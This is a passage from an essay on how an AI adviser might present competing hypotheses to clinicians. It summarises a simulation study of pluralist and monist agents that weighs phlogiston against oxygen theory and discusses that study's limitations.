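An adviser can also preserve an alternative by describing it alongside the favoured view. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated "pluralist" agents, which hold two theories at once. These agents keep a separate set of predictions for each theory and a degree of support for the theory itself. "Monist" agents keep only one set of estimates and adjust it as evidence comes in.

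The example is the 18th-century dispute about burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and so gets lighter, while under the oxygen theory it can gain mass by taking something in. After each observation, a pluralist agent uses Bayes' rule to update the odds between the theories, much as the clinicians did with the two treatments.

In the first experiment, burned substances lost mass for 80 rounds and then began to gain it. The pluralist agents first favoured phlogiston, then became uncertain, and finally switched to oxygen. Monist agents can only shift their numerical estimates and cannot represent that one explanation has replaced another.

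Hallgren and colleagues then varied what agents shared. Eight agents observed only how much gas a burning substance took up, which fitted both the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Another eight observed only its change in mass. When the agents shared only their predictions within each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

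In another experiment, four agents received full evidence that substances now gained mass, while 20 received only weak evidence. When agents shared their support for the theories, the 20 became nearly certain of the oxygen theory. When agents shared only their predictions, the 20 predicted slightly more accurately but adopted the oxygen theory even more slowly than when agents shared nothing. The 20 changed theories soonest when agents shared both, and they also predicted better than when agents shared support alone.

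Hallgren and colleagues suggest that an AI should be able to hold several theories and report both what each predicts and its own beliefs about them. Summarizing only the predictions leaves out which theory the evidence favours. A useful answer for the clinicians would describe what to expect if each treatment were the better one, how strongly the evidence supports each possibility, and which result would change that assessment.

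This kind of answer mainly addresses fragmentation and the loss of shared evidence. Clinicians who have seen different patients could learn why others disagree with them, but the answer would be longer and harder to act on. It also might not prevent premature consensus. If the AI tells every clinician that there is 60% support for the old treatment, those who think only of the next patient will all prescribe it.

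The simulation doesn't show that keeping a disfavoured theory leads to more discoveries, because the agents never choose experiments and neither theory can disappear. The better-informed agents were also right about oxygen. If they had been wrong, sharing their support could have spread the error. An AI that reports support for a treatment should therefore identify the trials or patients behind it. This would also help clinicians avoid counting the same evidence more than once.
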